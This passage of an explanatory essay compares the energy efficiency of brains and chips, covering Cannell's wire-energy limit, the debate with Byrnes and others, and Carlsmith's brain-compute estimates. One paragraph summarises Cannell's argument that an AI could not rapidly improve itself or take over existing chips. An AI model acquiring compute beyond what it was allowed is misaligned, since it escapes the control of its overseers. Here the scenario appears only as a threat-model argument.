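The energy needed per neuron is the better supported part of this argument. The exponent of 0.526 comes from only ten primate species, most of which eat plants or fruit. *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* (2016) objects that the model leaves out early humans' likely shift towards eating more meat and fat. Its own model drops the assumption that foraging efficiency depends on body mass, and it concludes that brains could grow without fire. National Geographic pointed out that gorillas have to eat for a long time because they live largely on leaves, which might be enough to explain their smaller brains. Food probably did limit the size of apes' brains, but it is unclear whether cooking removed that limit.

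This energy limit applies to foraging animals. A person with twice as many neurons would need about 410 more kilocalories a day, roughly the energy in four bananas, which most people today could easily eat.

### Birth size

There are two main explanations for why human babies don't have larger brains at birth. The older one is that the baby's head has to fit through the mother's pelvis, which walking upright is thought to keep narrow. The rival explanation is that a fetus needs more energy as it grows, and birth comes when its needs approach the most her body can provide.

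The evidence for either explanation is indirect. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* reports that the brain takes about 87% of a newborn's resting energy and 44% at the age of five. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* gives a lower figure for newborns, 65%. By either figure, the burden is much heavier than for a newborn chimpanzee. But these measurements were taken after birth, so they don't show that pregnancy ends because the mother can't supply any more energy. The tight fit between head and birth canal supports the pelvis explanation, but the fit would also be tight if something else had set the size of the head and the pelvis had evolved to be just wide enough. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to show whether pregnancies end at the same metabolic ceiling even in women whose pelvises have room to spare.

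Neither explanation puts a firm limit on the adult brain, which does most of its growing after birth. A constraint may not even be needed to explain small brains. If extra neurons brought an animal little benefit, its brain would stay small even with plenty of food and a wide pelvis. *Oxygen and the Spark of Human Brain Evolution* sorts theories of brain evolution into four families, including one about constraints and another about the benefits of a larger brain. Dettmers uses both the calorie and the pregnancy findings in his case against AGI, but a mother's metabolism has no obvious counterpart in a machine.

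### Axons, wiring and noise

The limits on wiring come from neurons. A spike travels because the current that enters one stretch of axon spreads along the inside and sets off the next stretch. A thicker axon has less internal resistance, so the current reaches further and the spike moves faster. According to Scientific American, doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use but raises its speed by only about 40%. At that rate, doubling the speed takes four times the width and four times the energy, and makes the axon fill sixteen times the volume. A coating of myelin, a fatty insulator, also speeds signals up.

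Larger brains need disproportionately more wiring because they have more neurons, which lie further apart, so there are more axons and each has to be longer. Long axons also have to be thicker to keep delays from growing. Grey matter grows mainly with the number and size of the cells, while white matter, the tissue made up of long axons, grows with the number, length and thickness of the axons. In humans white matter already takes up about half the brain, according to *Making BREAD*, although it uses less energy than grey matter because its axons have few ion channels.

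Brains have partly got around this by dividing into specialised areas, with dense connections inside each area and few between them. But Scientific American reports that as brains grow from species to species, neurons don't enlarge fast enough to stay equally well connected, and axons don't thicken fast enough to make up for the greater distances. Some evidence suggests that these connections affect intelligence. A 2009 brain-imaging study found that people with shorter paths between brain areas had higher IQs, and another linked direct communication to better working memory. The second study had only 29 subjects, and neither study shows that the connections cause these differences.

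Primates fit more neurons into a large brain than rodents do because primate neurons stay small in larger species. An owl monkey's brain has twice the mass of a marmoset's and twice as many neurons. In rodents, doubling brain mass adds only 60% more neurons, and a rodent with 100 billion neurons would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms. Dense packing may explain why humans have about 16 billion neurons in the cortex. *Evolutionary neuroeconomic adaptations of fast-spiking neurons in the human neocortex* gives this as the highest number on record for a mammal. Elephants and whales have larger brains but fewer cortical neurons.

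Delays matter less on the most important routes. Jiang (2026) notes in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* that mammal brains differ several thousandfold in volume, yet their main electrical rhythms run at similar frequencies. One proposed explanation is that a small number of very thick, fast axons link distant regions and keep them synchronized. The brain has room for a few such axons, but making them all that thick would take far too much space.

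Making neurons smaller would shorten the wires, but noise limits how small they can get. An axon carries spikes by opening and closing ion channels, protein valves so small that random thermal motion can open them by accident. A thick axon has thousands of channels, which average out these errors, but a thin one has too few to do so. According to calculations by the neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his collaborators, reported in Scientific American, axons become impossibly noisy at a diameter of about 150 to 200 nanometres, where a single channel opening by accident can set off a spike. The thinnest axons in the brain probably already produce about six false spikes a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100. Channels that were harder to open would open by accident less often, but each opening would take more energy.

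Chips face the same tradeoff between noise and energy as neurons, and they also need longer wires as they grow. But the numerical limits for neurons don't apply to chips. Signals travel far faster in optical fibre than in any axon, and engineers can change materials or start a design again, whereas evolution has had to keep modifying the same kind of cell for some 600 million years.

### Ten bits per second

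People handle information much more slowly than these figures for neurons suggest. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) collected measurements from almost a century of research and concluded that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A very good typist hits 10 keys a second, and English text carries only about 1 bit per character because the next letter is usually easy to guess, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Zheng and Meister count only differences that matter to the task, so they leave out how hard the typist hits each key, which doesn't affect the text.

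| Task | What the estimate counts | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits in 5 minutes | 4.9 |
| Reacting to one of several lamps | the choice of key | about 5 |
| Playing Tetris at top level | position and rotation of each piece | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 characters a second | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
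| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 characters a second | 28–45 |
| Speaking (17 languages) | speech rate × information density | 39 |
| Recognising objects | images shown for half a second | 30–50 |

The cube and card figures cover only the time spent looking, so slow fingers can't be the main reason. The senses aren't slow either, since the colour-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second. A single neuron in the cortex transmits about 10 bits a second, as much as the whole person. Zheng and Meister estimate that the information rate of the senses is about 100 million times that of behaviour.

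One objection to the figure of 10 is that several entries in the table are three to five times higher. The speech figure depends partly on what is counted. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025) cites 39 bits a second for the sounds of speech but only about 13 for the words. Zheng and Meister say that some of their figures could be off by a factor of two either way. "Between 5 and 50" would describe the table more fairly, and Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, also describes a bottleneck of less than 50 bits a second. But using that range hardly changes a gap of 100 million.

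A more serious objection is that the tasks leave out most of what the nervous system does. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the rate would be vastly higher if it included the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. He still finds the estimate convincing for conscious tasks. The low figure is therefore the relevant one for an AGI that only does intellectual work, but a robot that moves like a person would have to match a much higher rate.

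People may also think faster than they act. Jiang notes that every measurement comes from behaviour that passes through a body, so a faster inner stream of plans or ideas could exist unmeasured. Zheng and Meister doubt that one exists. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time, although a player who could follow many lines at once would have a huge advantage.

A shortage of neurons doesn't seem to be why the brain handles only one thought at a time. Zheng and Meister cite a simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons that reproduces many features of simple decision-making, and an image-recognition network with 650,000 artificial neurons, which would correspond to a few square millimetres of cortex. The human prefrontal cortex, which is heavily involved in planning, has as many neurons as 5,000 fruit flies. Nobody has identified why it is limited to one task at a time. Zheng and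 Meister suggest that brains first evolved to steer a single body, which can only move in one direction at a time, and that abstract thought inherited this arrangement. If so, the limit comes from how the brain is organised, and a machine organised differently wouldn't have it.

Machines already exceed this rate. The Rubin GPU in the earlier example writes 96 tokens a second in a single conversation. At about four characters per token and 1 bit per character, that is nearly 400 bits a second, or the output of about 40 fast typists. This compares only the speed of writing, not the quality of the thinking behind it. Machines also take in more information. A person who absorbed 10 bits a second without sleeping for 100 years would take in less than 4 gigabytes, and NVIDIA's standard training job of 100 trillion tokens contains about 13,000 times as much. People nonetheless learn to speak and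 read from a tiny fraction of that amount of text.

### How the brain saves energy

Some of the brain's apparent limits are ways of saving energy. One example comes from experiments on the synapse that passes signals from the retina to the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. *Energy-efficient information transfer at thalamocortical synapses* explains that larger currents at this synapse would transmit more information, but the natural current transmits the most per joule. Designers of a machine with plenty of power could reasonably give up some of that efficiency to transmit more information.

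*Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* (Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviews how the brain saves energy through its architecture, signalling and learning. In its architecture, most connections are short. *Making BREAD* adds that the brain packs its wiring in three dimensions and that, despite the short connections, any two neurons are only a few connections apart. Chip designers would like to build in three dimensions too, but a stack of hot chips is hard to cool, whereas the brain spreads its 20 watts through more than a kilogram of tissue. The brain also saves energy in signalling because neurons fire rarely. Their dendrites, the branches that receive signals, can do some of the processing locally, and *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* proposes copying this in artificial networks to reduce the data they move.

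Learning may save energy too, particularly during sleep. *Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency* describes a simulated network that learned to recognise handwritten digits from three examples of each. Then 2,000 seconds of simulated deep sleep weakened connections specific to single examples and strengthened those between examples of the same digit. The network's accuracy rose from about 60% to 70%, and its estimated power use fell by about 18%. The model is small, however, and its energy formula is meant for comparing simulations, not for predicting how much energy a real brain uses.

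Toyoizumi and colleagues emphasize how steady the brain's energy use is. Quanta Magazine's *How much energy does it take to think* (2025) reports an analysis of brain-imaging studies in which active tasks took only 5% more energy than rest. The review suggests that the brain may save energy during active work by using processes that already run in the background. An hour of hard thinking adds only about 3,600 joules to the 72,000 that the brain would have used at rest, so comparisons with chips can differ about twentyfold depending on whether they include the resting energy.

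## Is the brain already near the physical limit?

Brains and chips both spend much of their energy moving signals. Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* uses this similarity to argue that no ordinary computer could do the brain's work with much less energy than the brain uses. Eliezer Yudkowsky had claimed that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows. If Yudkowsky is right, hardware that matches the brain's efficiency can keep improving for a long time, whereas Cannell's argument implies that most of the possible improvement will already have been made.

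### The argument from wires

Cannell starts with the energy needed to send one bit along a wire.

1. He divides the wire into tiles about a nanometre long, roughly the quantum wavelength of an electron with an energy of 1 electronvolt (1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules). Each tile acts as a tiny computer that receives a bit and hands a copy to the next.
2. The new bit overwrites the old one, so every tile has to pay the energy cost of erasing a bit. To keep errors rare, Cannell charges each tile 0.1 to 1 electronvolt. One electronvolt is 56 times the Landauer limit.
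3. A millimetre of wire has a million tiles, so each bit takes 16 to 160 femtojoules per millimetre, which Cannell rounds to 10 to 100. Real chips fall in the same range. One test circuit he cites used 40.4.
4. His figures imply that the brain has about a million kilometres of axons and dendrites, or 10¹⁸ tiles, which carry 10 bits a second on average. At 10⁻¹⁹ joules per tile, that takes 1 watt. Less reliable signals would need about 0.1 watts.

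He then adds the synapses, treating each as a device that multiplies an incoming signal by a stored strength, though whether that can be compared with a chip's arithmetic is disputed. An analog multiplier with 8-bit precision needs about 100,000 charged particles to average out the noise. For the whole brain, this comes to another 0.1 to 1 watt.

The minimum power is therefore between 0.2 and 2 watts. Cannell puts the brain's power use at 10 watts and concludes that it is within about a factor of ten of the limit for its size. But his ranges imply that the brain uses 5 to 50 times the minimum, or 10 to 100 times with the usual figure of 20 watts.

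Cannell explains the brain's slowness in the same way. Since a faster circuit draws more power, a designer with only 10 watts can build a huge, slow memory or a small, fast one. Evolution produced the huge, slow one, and he thinks this was the better design because an animal that learns all its life needs somewhere to store what it has learned.

By his estimate, a GPU from 2021 could do enough arithmetic to run a brain-sized network but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed to hold it. Holding one such network would take about 1,000 GPUs. Together they could run 1,000 copies of it at roughly the brain's speed, using about 1 kilowatt per copy. The copies would have to share each reading of the memory, because reading every connection 100 times a second for a single copy would take 300 kilowatts.

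This part of the argument still holds fairly well. NVIDIA's Rubin GPU needs 15 milliseconds to read its 288 GB of memory once. If a network fills that memory, the GPU can run only about 67 steps a second, which is slower than a neuron's peak firing rate. A network that uses only some of its parameters at each step can run faster.

In a 2023 follow-up, *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell applied these arguments to the fear that an AI could become vastly more intelligent than people within days. He described the brain as close to the point where a designer can improve speed, size or energy use only by giving up something else. He argued that an AI could not quickly get much better chips, because new ones take months or years to make, and could not simply take over more of the existing ones. He put the world's stock of high-end GPUs at under a million, enough for about 10²⁶ FLOP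 a day, and thought that training a human-level system would take 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP.

The supply figure is badly out of date, since the Colossus 2 data centre alone now has the equivalent of 1.475 million H100s. Cannell claimed that hardware leaves little room for a sudden leap, not that AI would stay near human level for good. In *Brain Efficiency*, he expects the world could power billions of brain-scale agents at 1 kilowatt each, and eventually up to a trillion at 10 watts.

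### Does a wire copy its bits?

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel was impressed by Jake Cannell's essay and puzzled that so few people had discussed it. In April 2023 he posted *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, which drew more than a hundred comments.

Yudkowsky objected that the conclusion fails a basic sanity check. A synapse releases about 10,000 molecules to pass on one spike, thousands of ions flow through the membrane, and the cell then has to pump everything back. He could not see how this process could be within even a factor of a thousand of the limit. Cannell replied that a synapse also reads a stored strength, multiplies by it and adjusts it, and that the many particles make the multiplication precise.

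That reply assumes the multiplication has to be analog. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), by a writer called DaemonicSigil, points out that physics doesn't require this. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally means erasing at most 16 bits, which takes at least 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 for Cannell's analog version. Cannell called the comparison nonsense because it ignores the wiring and reliability of any multiplier that engineers could build. His objection is fair in practice, since nobody knows how to build a multiplier that erases only its inputs, but a thermodynamic limit doesn't depend on what engineers can build.

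DaemonicSigil made the same distinction about wires. Erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy, but moving one does not. A hard drive drifting through space, for example, carries its data any distance without using energy. Cannell accepted that optical and superconducting links can avoid the loss. He had set them aside as too bulky or impractical for the short connections inside a chip, and said his limit applied only to conventional computers.

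In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023), Steven Byrnes, who has a doctorate in physics, went further and denied that the limit holds even for ordinary metal wires. A transistor might take 0.1 nanoseconds to raise the voltage of a wire a tenth of a millimetre long on a chip, while a signal at half the speed of light crosses the wire in less than a hundredth of that time. The wire's voltage therefore rises along its whole length together.

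Copying one bit onto another uses energy only because it erases whatever the second bit held. Neighbouring stretches of Byrnes's wire never had different voltages, so the whole wire holds one bit, whatever its length, and there is nothing to erase.

Byrnes then had to explain why Cannell's figure comes so close to real chips. The energy lost in charging a wire grows with the square of the voltage. Ordinary transistors need about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, and chips use the same voltage on the wires between them. One commenter gave the capacitance of wires in an Intel process as 0.15 picofarads per millimetre. Byrnes counts half of CV² as the average loss per bit, so:

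- At 500 millivolts: ½ × 0.15 × 10⁻¹² × 0.5² = 19 femtojoules per millimetre
- At 0.7 millivolts: ½ × 0.15 × 10⁻¹² × 0.0007² = 0.00004 femtojoules per millimetre

The first result is within Cannell's range, even though the calculation doesn't involve tiles. The second, which uses the voltage Byrnes calculates a wire would need just to carry a signal clearly above its own electrical noise, is about 500,000 times lower. So the match with real chips isn't evidence for the tiles, because the standard theory of wires predicts the same number for a different reason.

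To achieve that saving, engineers would need switches that work at very low voltages, or a tiny converter at every transistor to step the voltage up. Byrnes lists several candidates, including stacks of crystals that turn voltage into pressure and back, mechanical switches, and transistors that rely on quantum tunnelling. The US National Science Foundation put $50 million over ten years into a research centre that pursued such ideas. Byrnes thinks several are sound in principle but isn't counting on any of them reaching commercial chips. Cannell's number may therefore describe chips for years to come, even though his explanation of it is wrong.

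Another commenter checked the papers by Ralph Cavin, Victor Zhirnov and colleagues that the tile model comes from. The papers do assign an energy to each tile of wire, but as a simplification for the densest possible chip, where each switch passes copies of its output to about four others. For longer wires, they use the same capacitance formula as Byrnes. This is probably the most damaging finding for Cannell, because he had repeatedly asked his critics whether they thought those papers were mistaken.

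### The cable calculation

Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the estimate of how far ordinary chips can improve, took a position in between. He found the tile model physically strange, but its match with real wires seemed too good to be chance. He doubted that anyone could beat Cannell's limit by a wide margin, and suggested checking it against an actual cable.

Cannell had said he would change his mind if someone found an ordinary wire that used clearly less than 2 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. Byrnes proposed sealing 30 metres of Ethernet cable in an insulated box while it carried 40 billion bits a second. The cable would give off 2.4 watts of heat at Cannell's threshold, but Byrnes expected less than 0.05 watts. The commenter spxtr, a physicist who works on nanoelectronics, instead did a calculation for 100 metres of rigid coaxial cable, which has one conductor running down the middle of another.

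1. **Loss.** The manufacturer's figure is 10.9 decibels per 100 metres at 5 gigahertz, so the fraction of power that arrives is 10^(−1.09), or 8.1%. If 1 watt goes in, 81 milliwatts come out and 919 become heat. (The original post has 94 and 906, a small slip.)
2. **Noise.** Thermal noise power is kT times the bandwidth. At 370 kelvin and 5 gigahertz, that is 2.6 × 10⁻¹¹ watts.
3. **Capacity.** By Shannon's formula, a channel can carry at most B × log₂(1 + S/N) bits a second, where B is the bandwidth, S the received signal power and N the noise power. Here S/N is about 3.2 billion, which gives 158 billion bits a second.
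4. **Energy per bit.** 0.919 watts ÷ 158 billion bits a second ÷ 100,000 millimetres = 5.8 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, or 0.058 femtojoules per bit per millimetre.

The slip therefore hardly matters: spxtr got about 0.05. Either figure is less than a hundredth of the bottom of Cannell's range.

The third step is the weak one, because no real receiver could distinguish signals finely enough to reach that capacity, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. Suppose the sender uses only 1 milliwatt and the cable carries 5 billion bits a second, one for each cycle of bandwidth. The signal arrives at about 64 millivolts, with millions of times the power of the thermal noise. The loss is then 0.0018 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, over 5,000 times below Cannell's range. Erdil derived a formula for the limit as the power falls towards zero. With the corrected loss, it gives 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ femtojoules, although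 the data would then travel infinitely slowly. He called spxtr's calculation fairly convincing. DaemonicSigil had reached a similar result from typical cable losses, estimating a loss of roughly kT per foot, compared with at least kT per nanometre in Cannell's model.

Cannell answered with the specifications of real cables, which come to about 1 to 5 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. As spxtr pointed out, those are power ratings for whole devices, including the electronics at each end, so the wire itself must lose less. Even 1 to 5 femtojoules is below the original range. Cannell accounted for that by using longer tiles for thick wires, based on how far an electron travels in copper before it hits something. A model whose tile length can change to suit the wire is much harder to prove wrong, so its correct predictions are weaker evidence for it.

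### What remains of the limit

In his reply to Byrnes, Cannell said he regretted using the word "fundamental" and had meant the densest possible nanoscale devices, in which single electrons represent bits. Larger wires can use less energy per bit, but they take up space that a brain or chip doesn't have. The coaxial cable is over two centimetres thick, which is too large to fit inside a chip.

Thickness alone doesn't justify the limit, though. In the prize thread, Byrnes imagined a coaxial wire with a core one nanometre across. Its capacitance depends on the ratio of the inner and outer diameters, not their size, so at 10 millivolts it would lose only 0.0012 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. Cannell objected that low voltages need too many electrons for such a thin wire. But charging a millimetre of it takes about 1,500 electrons, and at Byrnes's figure of 90 free electrons per cubic nanometre,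 the copper core has around 70 million. The real drawback is that such a thin wire has high resistance, so it would be slow.

Length makes more difference. A shorter wire has less capacitance, so random thermal motion shifts its voltage more and the signal has to be stronger. In a millimetre of Byrnes's imaginary wire, the noise is about 0.4 millivolts, so a 10-millivolt signal is easily distinguished. In a hundredth of a millimetre, the noise is about 4 millivolts, and a 10-millivolt signal would no longer be reliable. Byrnes was willing to accept a minimum of perhaps 20 kT per bit for a whole wire of any length. That is about half an electronvolt, close to Cannell's figure for each nanometre. The two estimates are therefore roughly equal for wires a few nanometres long, but differ by a factor of about a million for a one-millimetre wire.

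Cannell also thought it significant that axons and chips use similar amounts of energy per bit despite being made of different materials. By his estimate, the thinnest axons use about 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre and insulated ones about 5. But two examples can't establish a law, and Byrnes's account of chips depends on the voltage that transistors need, which has nothing to do with axons.

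Gietelink Oldenziel announced the results in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023). Byrnes, DaemonicSigil and Erdil won $150 each, and Cannell paid part of the prize money. The announcement also highlighted spxtr's comments, including the cable calculation. The awards were for moving the debate forward, and Gietelink Oldenziel called himself a layman, so they don't settle who was right. But he had once given a talk on Cannell's ideas, and he now thought the tile model "likely invalid", though he still found much of the discussion of design tradeoffs sensible.

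In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel, a physicist, also thought it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near the Landauer limit, and noted that some biological systems use billions of molecules to communicate about 5 bits. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert argued that the brain uses so much energy that one should presume evolution has made it highly efficient. These views are compatible, because evolution may have made the brain about as efficient as living cells can be while leaving it far from the physical limit for other materials.

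### What inefficiency costs

Byrnes had been reluctant to join the debate at all, because he thought little depended on it. Suppose that a machine as capable as a person needs 1,000 times the brain's power:

- 20 watts × 1,000 = 20 kilowatts
- 20 kilowatts × $0.10 per kilowatt-hour = $2 an hour

Cooling and other overheads might raise that to $3. The US federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour, and the machine could draw about 3,600 times the brain's power before its own electricity cost that much. For most intellectual work, a machine could be far less efficient than the brain and still be cheap to power. The comparison is less favorable for robots, which have to carry their energy with them, and Cannell thinks this is partly why robotics has lagged behind.

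A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* compared brains and computers to birds and planes. Birds fly further per calorie, but planes can burn cheap fuel and get from New York to London much faster. Efficiency also doesn't determine how good the thinking is. As another commenter noted, Einstein's brain didn't use twice as much power as anyone else's, so a great deal must depend on what a brain does with its energy.

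Cannell replies that there is little left to gain from better methods either, because evolution and AI researchers searched separately and both ended up with neural networks. He admits that this argument is "softer and less quantitative" than the one about hardware. It also doesn't cover methods that need thousands of steps in a row, which a computer could use but brains could never have evolved, because they have time for only about a hundred steps in a second.

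Cannell largely agreed with Byrnes about electricity. He estimated that each agent would use 1 kilowatt, or about $2,000 a year with cooling, while renting the hardware would cost $5,000 to $20,000 in total. Both expected chips to run short before power. But Cannell thinks energy will become a larger part of the cost as chips stop improving, because owners will no longer have better chips to upgrade to and can use each one for much longer.

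In 2023, for example, an H100 chip cost $30,000 and five years of electricity for it cost $3,000, so electricity was 9% of the total. If the same chip stayed in use for 20 years, electricity would cost $12,000, or 29% of the total. If chips also became ten times cheaper to make, electricity's share would be 80%. Halving the energy per operation would then cut the cost of running an AI by 40%, compared with less than 5% today.

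Energy would also limit how many such machines could run at once. Cannell put the world's power production at just under 5 terawatts. All of it would run 250 million machines at 20 kilowatts each, or 5 billion at 1 kilowatt.

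## How much computing is a brain worth?

Comparing how much computing a brain and a chip do per joule requires a figure for how much computing each does. A chip's figure is on its datasheet, but for the brain there are only brain-equivalent estimates of the FLOP/s or memory a computer would need to do what a human brain does. Published estimates range from about 10¹² to 10⁴³ FLOP/s, depending mostly on how much biological detail the estimator thinks a computer has to copy.

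The most thorough estimate is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith, a philosopher by training who worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods. He thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at under 10%.

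### Counting synapses

The method he trusts most works out what a computer would have to calculate to model the brain's signalling. A process inside a neuron can affect behaviour only if it changes the signals that the neuron sends, so the model can ignore everything else. The sum is short:

1. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, or 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses.
2. Each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second on average.
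3. So 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arrive at synapses every second.
4. At 1 to 100 FLOP per arriving spike, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Many older estimates assumed about 100 spikes a second. Carlsmith's much lower rate rests mainly on the 2003 energy estimate that Sandberg also quotes. By that estimate, the cortex has enough energy for its neurons to fire about 0.16 times a second, or 0.94 if every assumption is chosen to lower the energy used per spike. This limit is probably a little too low. Recordings often show higher rates, up to about 10 spikes a second, but electrodes may pick up active neurons more often than quiet ones. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex hardly fire. At 10 spikes a second, the top of the range would rise to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

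One FLOP per spike is enough if a spike only adds the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough, since synapses seem to have few distinguishable strengths (one study found at least 4.7 bits' worth). The allowance of up to 100 FLOP covers complications, such as learning and the rise and fall of a spike's effect over some 20 milliseconds. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar budgets 40 FLOP for the rise and fall and at least 10 for learning, which is one of the largest uncertainties. Slower chemical signals probably add little, because a neuron may have to fire several hundred times to release one packet of neuropeptides, which then drift to whole groups of cells.

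The computer also has to work out when each neuron fires. Sandberg cites a simple model that takes 13 FLOP per millisecond for each neuron and a detailed model of the ion currents that takes 1,200. For 10¹¹ neurons, the simple model takes 1.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and the detailed one 1.2 × 10¹⁷. Carlsmith's shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, which gives the same range as the estimate based on synapses.

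Other ways of modelling the brain can give much higher figures. If the computer updates every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived, it makes 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates a second, which must then be multiplied by the number of FLOP per update. One research group trained an artificial neural network to imitate a detailed simulation of a single cortical neuron. The network had to be so large that modelling every neuron in the brain this way would take about 10²¹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith gives this estimate little weight, because the network predicts the neuron's voltage and every spike very precisely, and thinking may not depend on such precision. He finds the reasons for going below 10¹³ FLOP/s more convincing, including that neurons are noisy and duplicate one another's work.

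### The eye, energy and communication

Another method scales up from a part of the brain whose job computers can already do. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec used the retina, which sends the brain about a million signals about edges and motion ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect each edge or motion, so the retina is worth 10⁹ instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which brings the total to 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

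The scaling from the retina to the brain is the weak step. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls an earlier estimate in which he scaled by the number of neurons instead and got 10¹³. Carlsmith finds factors from 1,000 to a million, depending on whether he scales by mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy. The retina also does more than Moravec counted, such as anticipating motion and adapting to changes in light. Neural networks that predict the retina's output need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which would put the whole brain at 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰.

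Carlsmith tried the same method on the visual cortex. An image-recognition network that uses 10⁹ FLOP per picture needs 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to process ten pictures a second, the rate at which people can recognise them. If the network would have to be 100 times bigger to match human vision, and if recognising images takes up 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01 to 0.1% of the brain, then the whole brain comes to 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Carlsmith calls the 100 and the 1% "very made-up", and other values give results from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

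Physics sets a rough upper limit on the brain's computing. At body temperature, the Landauer limit allows 20 watts to erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second, equivalent to roughly 10²¹ 8-bit operations. (Sandberg's figure of 1.6 × 10²² erasures uses less than half the correct energy per bit.) A brain could in principle exceed this limit by computing without erasing bits. Carlsmith is more persuaded by how much energy the brain's machinery wastes. The brain uses at most about 2 × 10²⁰ molecules of ATP per second, and the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who advised on the project, was very confident that the equivalent of a FLOP takes at least ten of them, which would limit the brain to 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second.

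The last method compares communication, assuming that a system which moves data about as well as a known computer probably calculates about as well too. Christiano estimated that the brain moves 10⁹ bytes a second over long distances and 10¹¹ between nearby neurons. NVIDIA's V100, a chip from before 2020, exceeds both rates, which suggests that the brain is worth no more than the V100's 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. But AI Impacts treated each arriving spike as a step through a network, compared the result with supercomputers, and got 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The two results differ by a factor of at least 100, so the method isn't much of a check on other estimates. Carlsmith, who didn't vet either result, puts little weight on them.

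### Kurzweil, Byrnes and the question of memory

The futurist Ray Kurzweil's estimates, as Carlsmith reports them, mostly fall in the same range. In 1999 Kurzweil multiplied 100 trillion connections by 200 calculations a second to get 2 × 10¹⁶. With Carlsmith's lower firing rates, the same connections would give only 10¹³ to 10¹⁴. In 2005 Kurzweil scaled up models of hearing and of the cerebellum and got 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵. He also gave 10¹⁹ as an upper bound for copying an individual's personality, allowing 1,000 calculations for each synaptic event.

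Steven Byrnes, who disagreed with Cannell about wires, regards 10¹⁴ FLOP/s as a very conservative upper bound for AGI. He accepts 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ arriving spikes a second and allows one FLOP for each. He expects the real requirement to be much lower, perhaps by a factor of a hundred, because a programmer who understood the brain's methods could write them directly for a chip instead of simulating neurons. Imitating an old game console shows the difference. The Super Nintendo ran at about 3 megahertz, and in the 1990s a 25-megahertz PC could imitate it well enough to play the games. A program that aimed to reproduce the console perfectly struggled in 2011 on a 3-gigahertz PC. Byrnes's factor of a hundred is a guess, however, because nobody has specifications for the brain like the ones programmers had for the console.

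Byrnes's estimate of memory is even further below the usual figures. At one byte per synapse, a brain holds 100,000 to a million gigabytes, but Byrnes thinks it stores about 10. He guesses that a tenth of the cortex holds the sort of knowledge found in a language model of 2022, such as grammar, vocabulary and celebrity gossip, and that this would compress to about 10¹⁰ bits. The whole cortex would then hold 10¹¹ bits, or a thousandth of a bit per synapse. As a check, a person who kept 100 bits a second for 25 years would store 10 gigabytes. That rate looks generous, since Zheng and Meister's figure for human behaviour is 10 bits a second.

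Byrnes argues that so many synapses hold so little information because each one calculates as well as stores, so a fact used in a thousand calculations may need a thousand synapses. The visual cortex, for example, has to learn to detect edges separately for each patch of the visual field, whereas a program can store one edge detector and use it everywhere. Cannell accepts that the brain may store little information but argues that this doesn't mean a machine could manage with a small memory, because compressed knowledge takes more work to use. Byrnes's estimate may also start too low. If the language models of 2022 lacked much of what people know about language, a tenth of the cortex holds more than Byrnes allows.

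A Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of memory, nearly 30 times what Byrnes estimates a brain needs. Storing one byte for every synapse would take 350 to 3,500 of these GPUs.

### Operations per joule

Dividing each estimate by the brain's 20 watts gives an energy efficiency that can be compared with the chip's. Rubin's peak at 8-bit precision is 9.7 × 10¹² FLOP per joule.

| Estimate | FLOP/s | FLOP per joule at 20 W | Compared with Rubin |
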